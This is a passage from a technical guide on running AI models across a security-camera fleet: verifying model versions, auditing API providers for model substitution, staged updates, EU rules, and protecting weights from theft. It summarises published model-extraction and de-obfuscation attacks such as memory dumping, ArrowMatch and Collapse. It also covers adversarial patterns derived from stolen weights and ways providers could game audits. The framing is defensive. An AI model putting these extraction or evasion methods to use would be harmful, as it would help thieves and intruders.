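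Not every device has a suitable chip. Asokan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such hardware was generally too complex and costly for the smallest devices. Software-only methods rely on precise timing and a direct connection, so they don't work over the internet. A third approach, used in a design called SMART, makes small changes to the processor. It stores the attestation program and its key in read-only memory, and only that program can use the key. This could suit the small door sensors, while a separate chip is probably justified for a camera that can run a 2 GB model.

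Attestation records what the camera loaded, but it doesn't prove that a particular alert came from that model. *TinyMLOps* describes methods that produce a mathematical proof of this with each answer. In research it cites, the proof added about 5% to the running time of small models that recognise digits or speech sounds, but proofs for large models still required an extremely large amount of computation.

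### Recognising a model from its answers

Test images work best when the team chooses them to tell two known versions apart. Suppose versions 41 and 42 disagree on 1% of images. If the team picks 50 images at random, the chance of including at least one on which they disagree is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. But the team has both models, so it can run them on a large collection and keep 50 images on which they disagree. Any camera still running version 41 should then differ from version 42 on the first test image.

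This is harder with an unknown model or a language model, which can word the same answer in many ways. Recent research on the problem looks at cloud services, where customers want to know whether a provider has replaced the model they pay for.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these give sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the prompt gives the same token every time.

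One such prompt isn't enough, because an unchanged model that picks between two tokens with equal probability will give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of tests. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts and sampled each three times. With an unchanged model, the three samples would match on every prompt in only about one test in a thousand.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine language models that they had altered slightly. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a similar cost, the next best method that uses only the output text scored 0.61. They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that it had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each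 service. The method doesn't work on every service because it needs undecided prompts, which they found for only 78% of the 131 services they searched.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some services report for each token. It detected three changes to one model at the provider Nebius between August and October 2025, and one change to xAI's Grok 4 between July and October. A detected change doesn't always mean someone has replaced the model, since at another provider the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a minor change to the tokenizer.

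Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, studied providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned text is to it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the texts somewhat more or less surprising. API-TAIL first adjusts for this shift, then counts the texts with z above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a set limit, which ranged from five to eight out of 200 texts.

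An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that ran the advertised model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The table shows how often the method detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B when it used 200 long responses.

| Substitute | 10% of requests replaced | 25% of requests replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
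| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, at an outside provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on the developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect and is also the model an outdated device is most likely to run. Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the last row. An outdated gateway would be easier to detect than these providers in one respect, because all its answers would come from the old model. However, Mei and colleagues didn't test full replacement. They work for TokenRhythm Technologies, and their study is a preprint.

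Quantisation can also cause false alarms. On services running Gemma with 4-bit weights, API-TAIL raised false alarms in 2% to 53% of audits of long responses, depending on the service. Some of these services also ignored the requested randomness setting, so quantisation may not be the only cause. A company that audits its site gateways should compare their answers with those of the exact quantised file they are supposed to run.

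None of these methods can rule out deliberate deception. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. An attacker who controls a gateway could do the same. For a device the company owns, comparing digests takes less work and is more precise, so output tests work best as an additional check.

### How Chrome and Windows expose model versions

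Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small language model, and let websites use it on the visitor's computer. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser tests the computer's graphics processor and then chooses a larger or smaller version of the model. Chrome looks for model updates each time it starts, downloads the new model in the background and switches to it without a restart. A request running during the switch may fail.

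A website can't find out which version of Chrome's built-in AI model a visitor has. When Ellis (2025) asked about this in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, the Google engineer Thomas Steiner replied that the model version is "on purpose not exposed to script". Users can see it on an internal settings page, but neither they nor developers can stay on an older version. Two visitors to the same website may therefore get different answers, and the developer can't record which model version produced them.

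Chrome also deletes the model if free disk space falls too low, even in the middle of a session, and downloads it again only when a website next requests it. According to Android Authority, Google asks for about 20 GB of free space on its help page before the first download. Chrome may also download adapters for particular tasks. Google notes that every new base model needs new adapters, so the two have to change together.

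Microsoft publishes more of this information for the AI components in Windows, in a release history that gives each component's version, date and support article. Notebookcheck counted nine such components in 2026. An administrator can compare the published versions with those listed in a computer's Windows Update history. However, the update history records what Windows installed, which is weaker evidence of which version is running than a digest of the model in memory.

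Chrome's approach suits a website that needs a short summary and can cope with small changes, but it would not work for the camera fleet, where the company has to know which model missed an intruder and be able to go back to an earlier one.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release sends an update to a small group of devices first and continues only if those devices work. The company might send version 42 to 100 cameras on Monday, 1,000 on Wednesday and the rest the following Monday. The inventory has to record each camera's stage, or it would count cameras still waiting for the update as outdated.

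The first group has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. If version 42 crashes one camera in 100, a group of 100 cameras has a 63% chance of including at least one crash, and a group of 1,000 will almost certainly include one. Each group should include all three camera types and several sites, since a fault may affect only one type or site.

A crash is easy to detect, but a model that misses people produces no error message. The company can check for this by comparing the updated cameras with similar cameras at the same sites that still run version 41. If the updated cameras raise 30% fewer alerts, the company should stop the release and look at the images.

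An authentic update can cause widespread damage if it is faulty and reaches every device at once. The security company CrowdStrike regularly sends its Falcon security software small content files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already been affected. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to interrupt their services.

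The file came from CrowdStrike, and no attacker was involved. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024, the new file used 21 input values, but the program reading it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it wasn't allowed to use and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because of a similar error.

Many customers had chosen to run an older, proven version of the Falcon program, but that setting didn't apply to content files. A company could make the same mistake if it tested its camera software carefully but not its model weights, because it regarded them as mere data. Many computers also crashed before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. A camera that returns to its old model after several failed starts avoids this problem, provided the new model can't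 damage the program that switches back.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its content files. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staging also leaves cameras in the last group with the old model's faults for longer. If version 42 closes a backdoor that intruders are already using, the company might shorten the stages from days to hours. There is little evidence on the best pace. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (2026) compared update policies for AI models in simulated mobile networks and found that always installing the newest version gave the shortest delays, but the simulation assumed that newer versions run faster.

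### Returning to old weights under a new version number

Suppose version 42 passes its trial on every camera, but a week later the company discovers that it often misses people at dusk. The cameras have raised their stored sequence number to 42 and now refuse version 41. The company could sign a permission to install an older version, but an attacker could save that permission and reuse it later.

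It is safer to release the old weights as version 43:

1. The team checks that version 41 has no known security flaw and works with the cameras' current runtime and the cloud service.
2. It creates a new manifest with the number 43 and the digests of version 41's files.
3. It signs the manifest and releases it in stages, like any other update.
4. Each camera accepts 43 because it is higher than 42.

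If a camera hasn't yet cleared version 41's files from its second slot to make room for the next download, it can compare their digests with the new manifest and reuse them. The company then has to send that camera only a manifest of a few hundred bytes instead of another 2 GB.

Versions 41 and 43 contain identical weights, so a digest of the weights alone is the same for both. The inventory should compare the digest of the whole manifest, which includes the version number. It should also record why the company went back to the earlier weights, or somebody may later release version 42's weights again, believing they are an improvement.

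### Should an outdated camera keep working?

The right response depends on what is wrong with the model the camera is running and what happens if the camera stops. A camera running a slightly less accurate old model is usually better than no camera, but a model the company never released could do anything.

| Situation | Response | At the camera site |
|---|---|---|
| Old model without a serious fault | Continue | The camera works normally, and the company keeps retrying |
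| Old model with a known weakness | Restrict | The camera still raises alerts, but guards also watch its live picture |
| Old model that no longer matches the cloud service | Restrict | The gateway translates the old codes or sends alerts directly to the guards |
| Known backdoor in use, or an unknown model | Stop the model | The camera only records or detects movement, and guards patrol the area |

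Restricting a device makes most sense when its model can trigger a physical action. If the cameras can also unlock a door for staff they recognise, an outdated camera could be allowed to keep raising alerts but not to open the door. Microsoft recommends independent approval or a fail-safe for actions with serious consequences. If a disconnected site can't get enough evidence about its machines, Microsoft advises postponing risky operations or checking again later.

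The company has to set these rules in advance, because a camera without a connection can't receive new instructions. At the power station, each camera could store a limit such as "restrict after 60 days without a newer signed statement". The limit should be longer than the normal interval between USB deliveries, so that one late delivery doesn't cause every camera to be restricted.

A camera should stop its model only after receiving a signed order from the company or finding that the model's digest is wrong. If a missed update alone could stop the model, an attacker could turn cameras off by blocking updates.

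### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. The duties below fall on the manufacturer, so they apply to the company if it sells its cameras under its own name. It has to:

- fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from new features
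- distribute security updates securely and usually free of charge, with information for users
- install security updates automatically by default where this suits the product, while letting users opt out or postpone them
- support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time
- keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later

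The Act became law in December 2024 and takes effect in steps. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. The update duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act has no separate rules for model weights. A trigger that makes cameras ignore an intruder would probably count as a vulnerability because somebody can exploit it, but slightly lower accuracy in the rain probably wouldn't. The company should therefore be able to release a security fix for a model without waiting for the next monthly version.

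The Act also doesn't explicitly require a manufacturer to know which version each device runs. An inventory would still help the manufacturer show that its fixes reached customers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest that version records and local logs can serve as evidence of meeting the Act's integrity requirements, but warn that such records don't prove compliance on their own.

Cameras sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the update duties unless the company substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty covers cameras regardless of sale date.

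## Protecting model weights from theft on gateways and devices

Every camera that runs the current model holds a copy of it, and someone who takes a camera off the wall may be able to extract that copy. Signing doesn't prevent this, because a signed file is still readable. A stolen copy also passes the signature check, so a thief can use the signature to show a buyer that the model is genuine.

### In transit, in storage and in memory

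A thief can copy weights as they cross a network, from a device's storage, or from memory while a program uses them.

| Where the weights are | Who could copy them | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Someone on the site's network | Encrypting the package | The thief gets the key elsewhere |
| In storage | The gateway's operator, or someone who removes a camera's storage chip | Encrypted files, with the key in protected hardware | The device's own software hands over the key |
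| In memory | Someone who controls the operating system or connects equipment to the device | A trusted execution environment (TEE) | The TEE has a flaw, or approved software leaks the weights |

Encrypting only the connection leaves the weights readable on the gateway. If the company encrypts the model package, a gateway can store and forward it without holding the key. Weights are hardest to protect in memory because ordinary processors need them decrypted to run the model.

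### How researchers extract models from apps

Most of the evidence on model theft comes from phone apps, which researchers can install on their own phones and take apart. The easiest method is to unpack an app and look for model files. According to Huang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues first showed that this worked, using a tool that recognised models by file extensions such as ".tflite".

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

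A second method works on encrypted models, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran apps on a phone they controlled and searched the memory for the decrypted model. They report a success rate of 66% for apps with encrypted models. The 18 different models they extracted appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with protected models, so the 66% probably refers only to the apps they ran. Some developers had encrypted their models several times or also encrypted the program code, but the decrypted model still appeared in memory.

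Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a skilled attacker could probably have extracted more. The figures are old, and developers may have become more careful since 2020, but attacks have also improved. Huang and colleagues describe DeMistify, a later tool that automatically finds, extracts and reuses models from apps. Another tool, THEMIS, adds ownership marks to models in finished apps, which requires reading and rewriting the model first. It succeeded with 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%), which suggests that most on-device models are still easy to reach.

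Some developers turn the model into program code so that there is no model file to find. REDLC, an attack on one common tool for doing this, analyses the resulting program and rebuilds a model that the attacker can train further.

In a third method, the attacker observes the device from outside while the model runs. Different operations use different amounts of power, so one attack used a program trained to recognise a model's structure from power measurements. Another, DeepCache, infers the types of operations, their settings and the optimised weights from how the model uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Knowing only the structure is much less useful than having the weights, but it can help an attacker build an imitation.

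Huang and colleagues caution that extracting a model can still be difficult when developers use their own encryption methods or unusual model formats. These measures may discourage a casual thief, but they offer less protection to a fleet of identical cameras, because a thief can buy one camera and work on it for months, and needs to succeed only once.

The small door sensors are harder to protect than the cameras. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed devices that run models with only kilobytes of memory and found that many have no TEE and can't run strong encryption protocols. It rated the severity of reading a model through an exposed hardware connection at 4.6 out of 10, and that of power measurements and similar attacks, which are more complicated to carry out, at 4.2. Many microcontrollers have built-in settings that close exposed hardware connections,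 so the company should turn them on before shipping the sensors.

### What stolen weights are good for

A thief saves the cost of developing or licensing a model, which Sun and colleagues estimate can be millions of dollars. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and suspect that many of these uses were illegal.

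Stolen weights also make other attacks easier to prepare. Suppose an intruder wants a jacket pattern that makes the camera model miss people. Trying patterns in front of a real camera is slow and may alert the guards. With a copy of the model, the intruder can calculate how each small change to the pattern affects detection and keep improving it in private. A computer that processes only ten images a second can test 864,000 a day. The finished pattern could work at all 40 sites.

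An attacker may not need an exact copy. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model a developer started from and uses it to build a similar one. Inputs that fooled the similar model also fooled the real one in 38 of 53 Android apps. Other attackers have trained substitutes by giving an app many inputs and recording its outputs. Encrypting the weights can't stop this, since anyone who owns a camera that runs the model can show it pictures and see which ones raise an alert.

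The least protected device can also expose the others. In one study that Huang and colleagues cite, researchers attacked models in iPhone apps by first studying the apps' Android versions. If one of the company's three camera types has no protected hardware, a thief will attack that one.

### Encrypting one package for 10,000 cameras

The company could encrypt a separate copy of the model for each camera, but a gateway could then no longer serve one file to its whole site. It would have to store 250 files, or 500 GB, and the cloud would again send 20 TB for each release. Two layers of keys avoid this:

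1. For each release, the company creates a random model key and encrypts the 2 GB package once.
2. It encrypts the model key separately for each camera, so that only a secret in that camera's hardware can unlock it.
3. The gateway gives every camera the same encrypted package, along with that camera's encrypted model key.
4. The camera unlocks the model key, decrypts the package and checks the files against the signed manifest.

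Ten thousand encrypted model keys of 100 bytes each take up only 1 MB. The signed manifest should also contain the digest of the encrypted file, so the gateway can check its stored copy without being able to read the model.

Giving each device its own key limits the damage if a thief extracts one. The key from camera 0977 can't unlock the model keys meant for other cameras. Once the company learns of the theft, it can stop sending new model keys to camera 0977, so the thief can't use the stolen key to read version 43.

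The thief can still read version 42, however, and that is the model all 10,000 cameras share. Replacing every key in the fleet would not take it back. Suppose each camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody steals it and extracts the model. The chance of at least one successful theft in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000

or about 63%. If better hardware makes extraction ten times less likely, the chance falls to about 10%. The company can reduce the risk, but with this many cameras it should also plan for a theft.

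### Making a copied model harder to use

Obfuscation changes a model's files so that they are hard to understand or reuse but still give the right answers. ModelObfuscator renames parts of the model, hides its weights inside custom operations and adds layers that do nothing useful. DynaMO links operations in random pairs and changes their weights, so the correct values emerge only when both run. NNSplitter moves a tiny share of the weights into trusted hardware. MMGuard, a related approach, ties a model to one app by making it give useless answers without a key derived from the app's signature.

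The table shows results that Huang and colleagues collected from the original studies.

| Defence | Measured protection | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% slower, 20% more memory | An attacker can observe the running app |
| DynaMO | Share of weights extracted falls from 99% to 53% | 28% more memory | An attacker still gets about half the weights |
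| NNSplitter | Accuracy falls to 10% without the hidden weights | Trusted hardware has to store and restore them | The hidden weights rejoin the model during use |
| MMGuard | A copied model doesn't work in another app | Startup takes 449 ms longer on average | An attacker can study the code that handles the key |

NNSplitter protected only 0.002% of the weights. In a 2 GB camera model with 8-bit weights, that would be about 40,000 of the 2 billion weights, few enough to fit in a small secure chip. MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and failed on the others mainly because it didn't support their models or operations.

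All four have the same basic weakness. The device must still produce correct answers, so everything needed to do so comes together on hardware the attacker may control. Obfuscation is easy enough to add as an extra obstacle, but the company shouldn't treat an obfuscated model as secret.

### Running all or part of the model in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the weights even from someone who controls the device's operating system. The safest design runs the whole model inside the TEE. With Offline Model Guard, for example, the device must prove which software is running in its TEE before it receives the encrypted model, and it decrypts the model only inside the TEE.

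Protected memory is often too small for a complete model. T-Slices, another design, loads one piece of the model at a time and leaves the rest encrypted in ordinary memory. Speed is a bigger problem, because many TEEs can't use the device's graphics processor or AI chip. Of the apps with models that Sun and colleagues found, more than half used a graphics processor.

Newer systems extend protection to the AI chip. TZ-LLM runs a complete language model this way on Arm processors. According to Huang and colleagues, the first word of an answer took 5% to 28% longer than without protection, and generating the rest took 1% to 5% longer. These delays would be acceptable for the site gateways' hourly reports. But such systems need support from the chip, the operating system and the AI software, and Huang and colleagues found no widely used system that offers this to ordinary developers.

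Keeping only the most sensitive layers in the TEE and running the rest outside it reduces overhead. TensorShield selects which weights to protect and ran up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE-based systems. Selecting them took 23 to 85 minutes of hardware measurements, plus repeated test runs. The company would also have to accept that part of its model is readable.

### ArrowMatch and the attempts to stop it

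Another way to use an unprotected graphics processor is to disguise the weights first. A language model spends most of its time multiplying inputs by tables of weights. The TEE gives the graphics processor a disguised version of the tables, then corrects the result.

Adding a table of random numbers, R, to W would hide the weights well. The graphics processor would calculate X(W + R), and the TEE would subtract XR. However, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, each takes about 16.8 million multiplications per unit of text. Practical schemes therefore use much simpler disguises, such as shuffling the columns of W and multiplying each one by a secret number.

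In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that an attack called ArrowMatch can undo these disguises on models fine-tuned from a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each column still points in nearly the same direction as in the public model. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length but not its direction.

Suppose a public model has the columns (4, 3) and (1, −2), and fine-tuning changes the first to (4.1, 2.9). The TEE halves this column to (2.05, 1.45) and moves it to another position. The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns point the same way. The disguised column scores 0.9996 against (4, 3) and −0.15 against (1, −2), so the attacker can tell its original position. After matching all the columns, the attacker estimates the columns' lengths from some of the model's answers and obtains a working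 imitation.

Five widely used schemes had this weakness, according to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction as well:

disguised column = p × original column + q × v

The secret numbers p and q differ from column to column, but v is the same for the whole table, so the correction takes about 12,000 multiplications in the example above instead of 16.8 million. Huang and colleagues report that the disguise adds 46% to the system's running time. With ArrowCloak in place, ArrowMatch worked little better than copying a model from its answers alone.

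Sharing v created a new weakness. Liu and colleagues used all the disguised columns to estimate the direction they shared, then removed it. What remained still resembled the public model closely enough to match the disguised columns to the public ones. Their attack recovered at least 99.92% of the matches in six tests. Three rebuilt models that classify text or images, including one based on GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals in 94% to 99.5% of cases. The attack needed only the public model, basic information about its design and the disguised weights.

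ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers trust to be hard. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, which doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break.

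Using more shared directions makes the attack less effective but adds to the TEE's work. With 64 directions, a rebuilt language model agreed with the original in 96% of cases. Agreement fell to 48% with 512 directions, although the attack still matched nearly every column.

Zhou and colleagues showed that several leading schemes disguise model weights by combining the same four basic methods. Their attack, Collapse, worked against ArrowCloak and two other schemes. Many schemes regularly change the secret numbers used in the disguise to protect the weights, but Collapse gets more information by comparing the resulting versions. It also needs a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data.

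Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises. With both added, the stolen model was on average no more accurate than one an attacker could build from the protected model's answers alone. They tested this defense only against the existing version of Collapse and don't claim it would stop an attack designed to defeat it.

ArrowMatch and its two successors all compare the disguised weights with a known public model, so they would have nothing to compare if a company had trained its model from scratch. Fine-tuning a public model is far more common, and a company that does this should run the whole model in a TEE or assume that a determined device owner can copy it.

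### Releasing the key for a limited time

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects weights only if the decryption key never reaches an unprotected program. Attestation-gated key release addresses this by keeping the package encrypted until a machine proves what it is running. Microsoft checks the machine and the package, and also requires the build system that made the package to provide evidence, as any other machine must.

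The Weight Custody Manifest is one proposed format for the rules. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released it as a developer preview in September 2026. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software and required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The steps below apply the proposal to the language model on a site gateway. They follow *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique.

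1. The gateway downloads the encrypted package, starts the approved software in its TEE and requests the key.
2. The key service replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that covers the random number, the digest of the running software and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the report, confirms that the hardware's certificates are still valid and looks for the software's digest in the manifest. It also confirms that this is the manifest it already trusts, since an attacker could submit a different one with valid signatures.
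5. It encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so only that TEE can read it.
6. The TEE decrypts the package, checks it against the release team's signature and loads the model.
7. Before the permission expires, the gateway repeats the process. If renewal fails, the software has to stop answering requests and erase the key.

The temporary key in step 3 stops a relay attack. A modified gateway could forward a genuine report from another gateway, but it couldn't read the model key that came back.

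If a graphics processor runs the model, it has to provide evidence too. Otherwise, Microsoft warns, the machine's administrator may be able to read the weights on their way to it. According to Liu and colleagues, mature protection of this kind exists mainly on recent NVIDIA server processors. Installing those at 40 sites just to write reports would be expensive.

The company also has to coordinate key release with software updates. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* notes that changes to the protected software can affect whether the machine receives its key. The company should update one gateway first, because if it updates all 40 overnight but forgets to add the new software's digest to the manifest, none of them will get a key when they restart.

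### What key release cannot guarantee

The public demonstration of Weight Custody Manifests tests only the decision rules. In Siddique's run, which used no real weights or protected hardware, the key service released a placeholder key to approved software and withheld it after the software's digest changed. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the project's 91 automated tests also use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic checks for graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a company would still need to test its own gateways.

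Software that passes attestation can still leak the model if it has a function for exporting the weights. In NVIDIA's design, the protected software leaves out unnecessary programs and gives administrators no way to log in. Emergency access needs separate approval.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem. Help Net Security reports that researchers have documented them on the chips that provide TEEs. It also reports that a valid signature doesn't reveal whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. A thief with that key could forge an attestation report on an ordinary computer and receive the model key. The key service should therefore accept only the company's 40 registered gateways, rather than any chip of an approved type. Locks and alarms on the gateway cabinets also help, because attestation doesn't detect someone opening the case.

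Finally, ending permission doesn't recover a copy. If a thief has already extracted the readable weights, they no longer need the key.

### Leases at sites without a connection

A disconnected gateway can't renew its key through a cloud service. One solution is to put a key service on site. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider places the keys and release rules in such a local service. The power station could use one to renew its gateway's key every day. But the key would then be in the same building as the encrypted model, so the service needs its own protected hardware and a different administrator. Information about newly discovered hardware attacks would also reach the service only when the next USB drive arrived.

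The alternative is a longer lease, perhaps 60 days for the power station with its monthly deliveries. A thief who kept the stolen gateway running could use the model until the lease expired, or for longer if they could turn back the TEE's clock.

Leases can make a stolen model less useful, but they can also make outages more harmful. A camera shouldn't stop running its model because a lease has expired, just as it shouldn't stop after a missed update. The company could use leases for the gateways' language model, since guards can read the original alerts if the hourly report fails. It could give the cameras keys that don't expire. The camera model would then be easier to steal, but the cameras would keep detecting people.

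### Proving ownership after a theft

A watermark is a hidden feature that helps an owner recognise a copied model. The owner changes some weights so that the model gives unusual answers to a few secret images. If a competitor's camera gives the same answers, it probably contains the owner's model. The owner can test this without seeing the competitor's weights.

THEMIS adds watermarks to finished device models without retraining them. Huang and colleagues report that the watermarks worked more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs could fall by up to 12.76% when the tool had no labelled data, which would be too much for a security camera. A company that watermarks its own model before release can use its training data to check the accuracy.

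A thief may damage the watermark by converting the model to another format or by changing the inputs and answers in the surrounding app. The company should also keep dated training records and signed manifests to support its claim.

Giving all cameras the same watermark wouldn't reveal where a thief got the model. A different watermark for each site could, but with three camera types and 40 sites, the company would have to test, sign and distribute 120 files per release instead of three. Watermarks also work much like backdoors, since both make a model give special answers to chosen inputs. The release team needs to know about the watermark so they don't mistake it for an attack, and should confirm that the secret images that trigger it can't suppress a real alert.

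### Deciding what to keep in the cloud

The surest way to prevent someone from extracting weights from a device is to keep the weights off it. This works best for valuable functions that can wait for a connection.

| Function | Must it work offline? | What a thief gains | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people | Yes | A way to develop patterns that hide intruders | On the camera, with encryption |
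| Recognising staff at doors | Yes | A way to develop images that pass as staff | On the gateway, in a TEE |
| Searching recordings from several sites | No | An expensive model | In the cloud |

Security functions are often the hardest to move to the cloud. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used cloud models, mostly for speech and language, and none for security-critical tasks. Developers tended to run face recognition and similar checks on the phone, where the model could respond to live images. Sending camera images to the cloud would also increase network traffic and expose recordings that the customer may want to keep on site.

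The company could also run a basic detector on the cameras that would cost little to replace, and send only unclear images to a better model in the cloud. If the connection fails, the cameras still raise alerts, though with more mistakes. Someone could try to imitate the cloud model by sending it many images, but the company can limit how many each site sends and investigate unusual requests.
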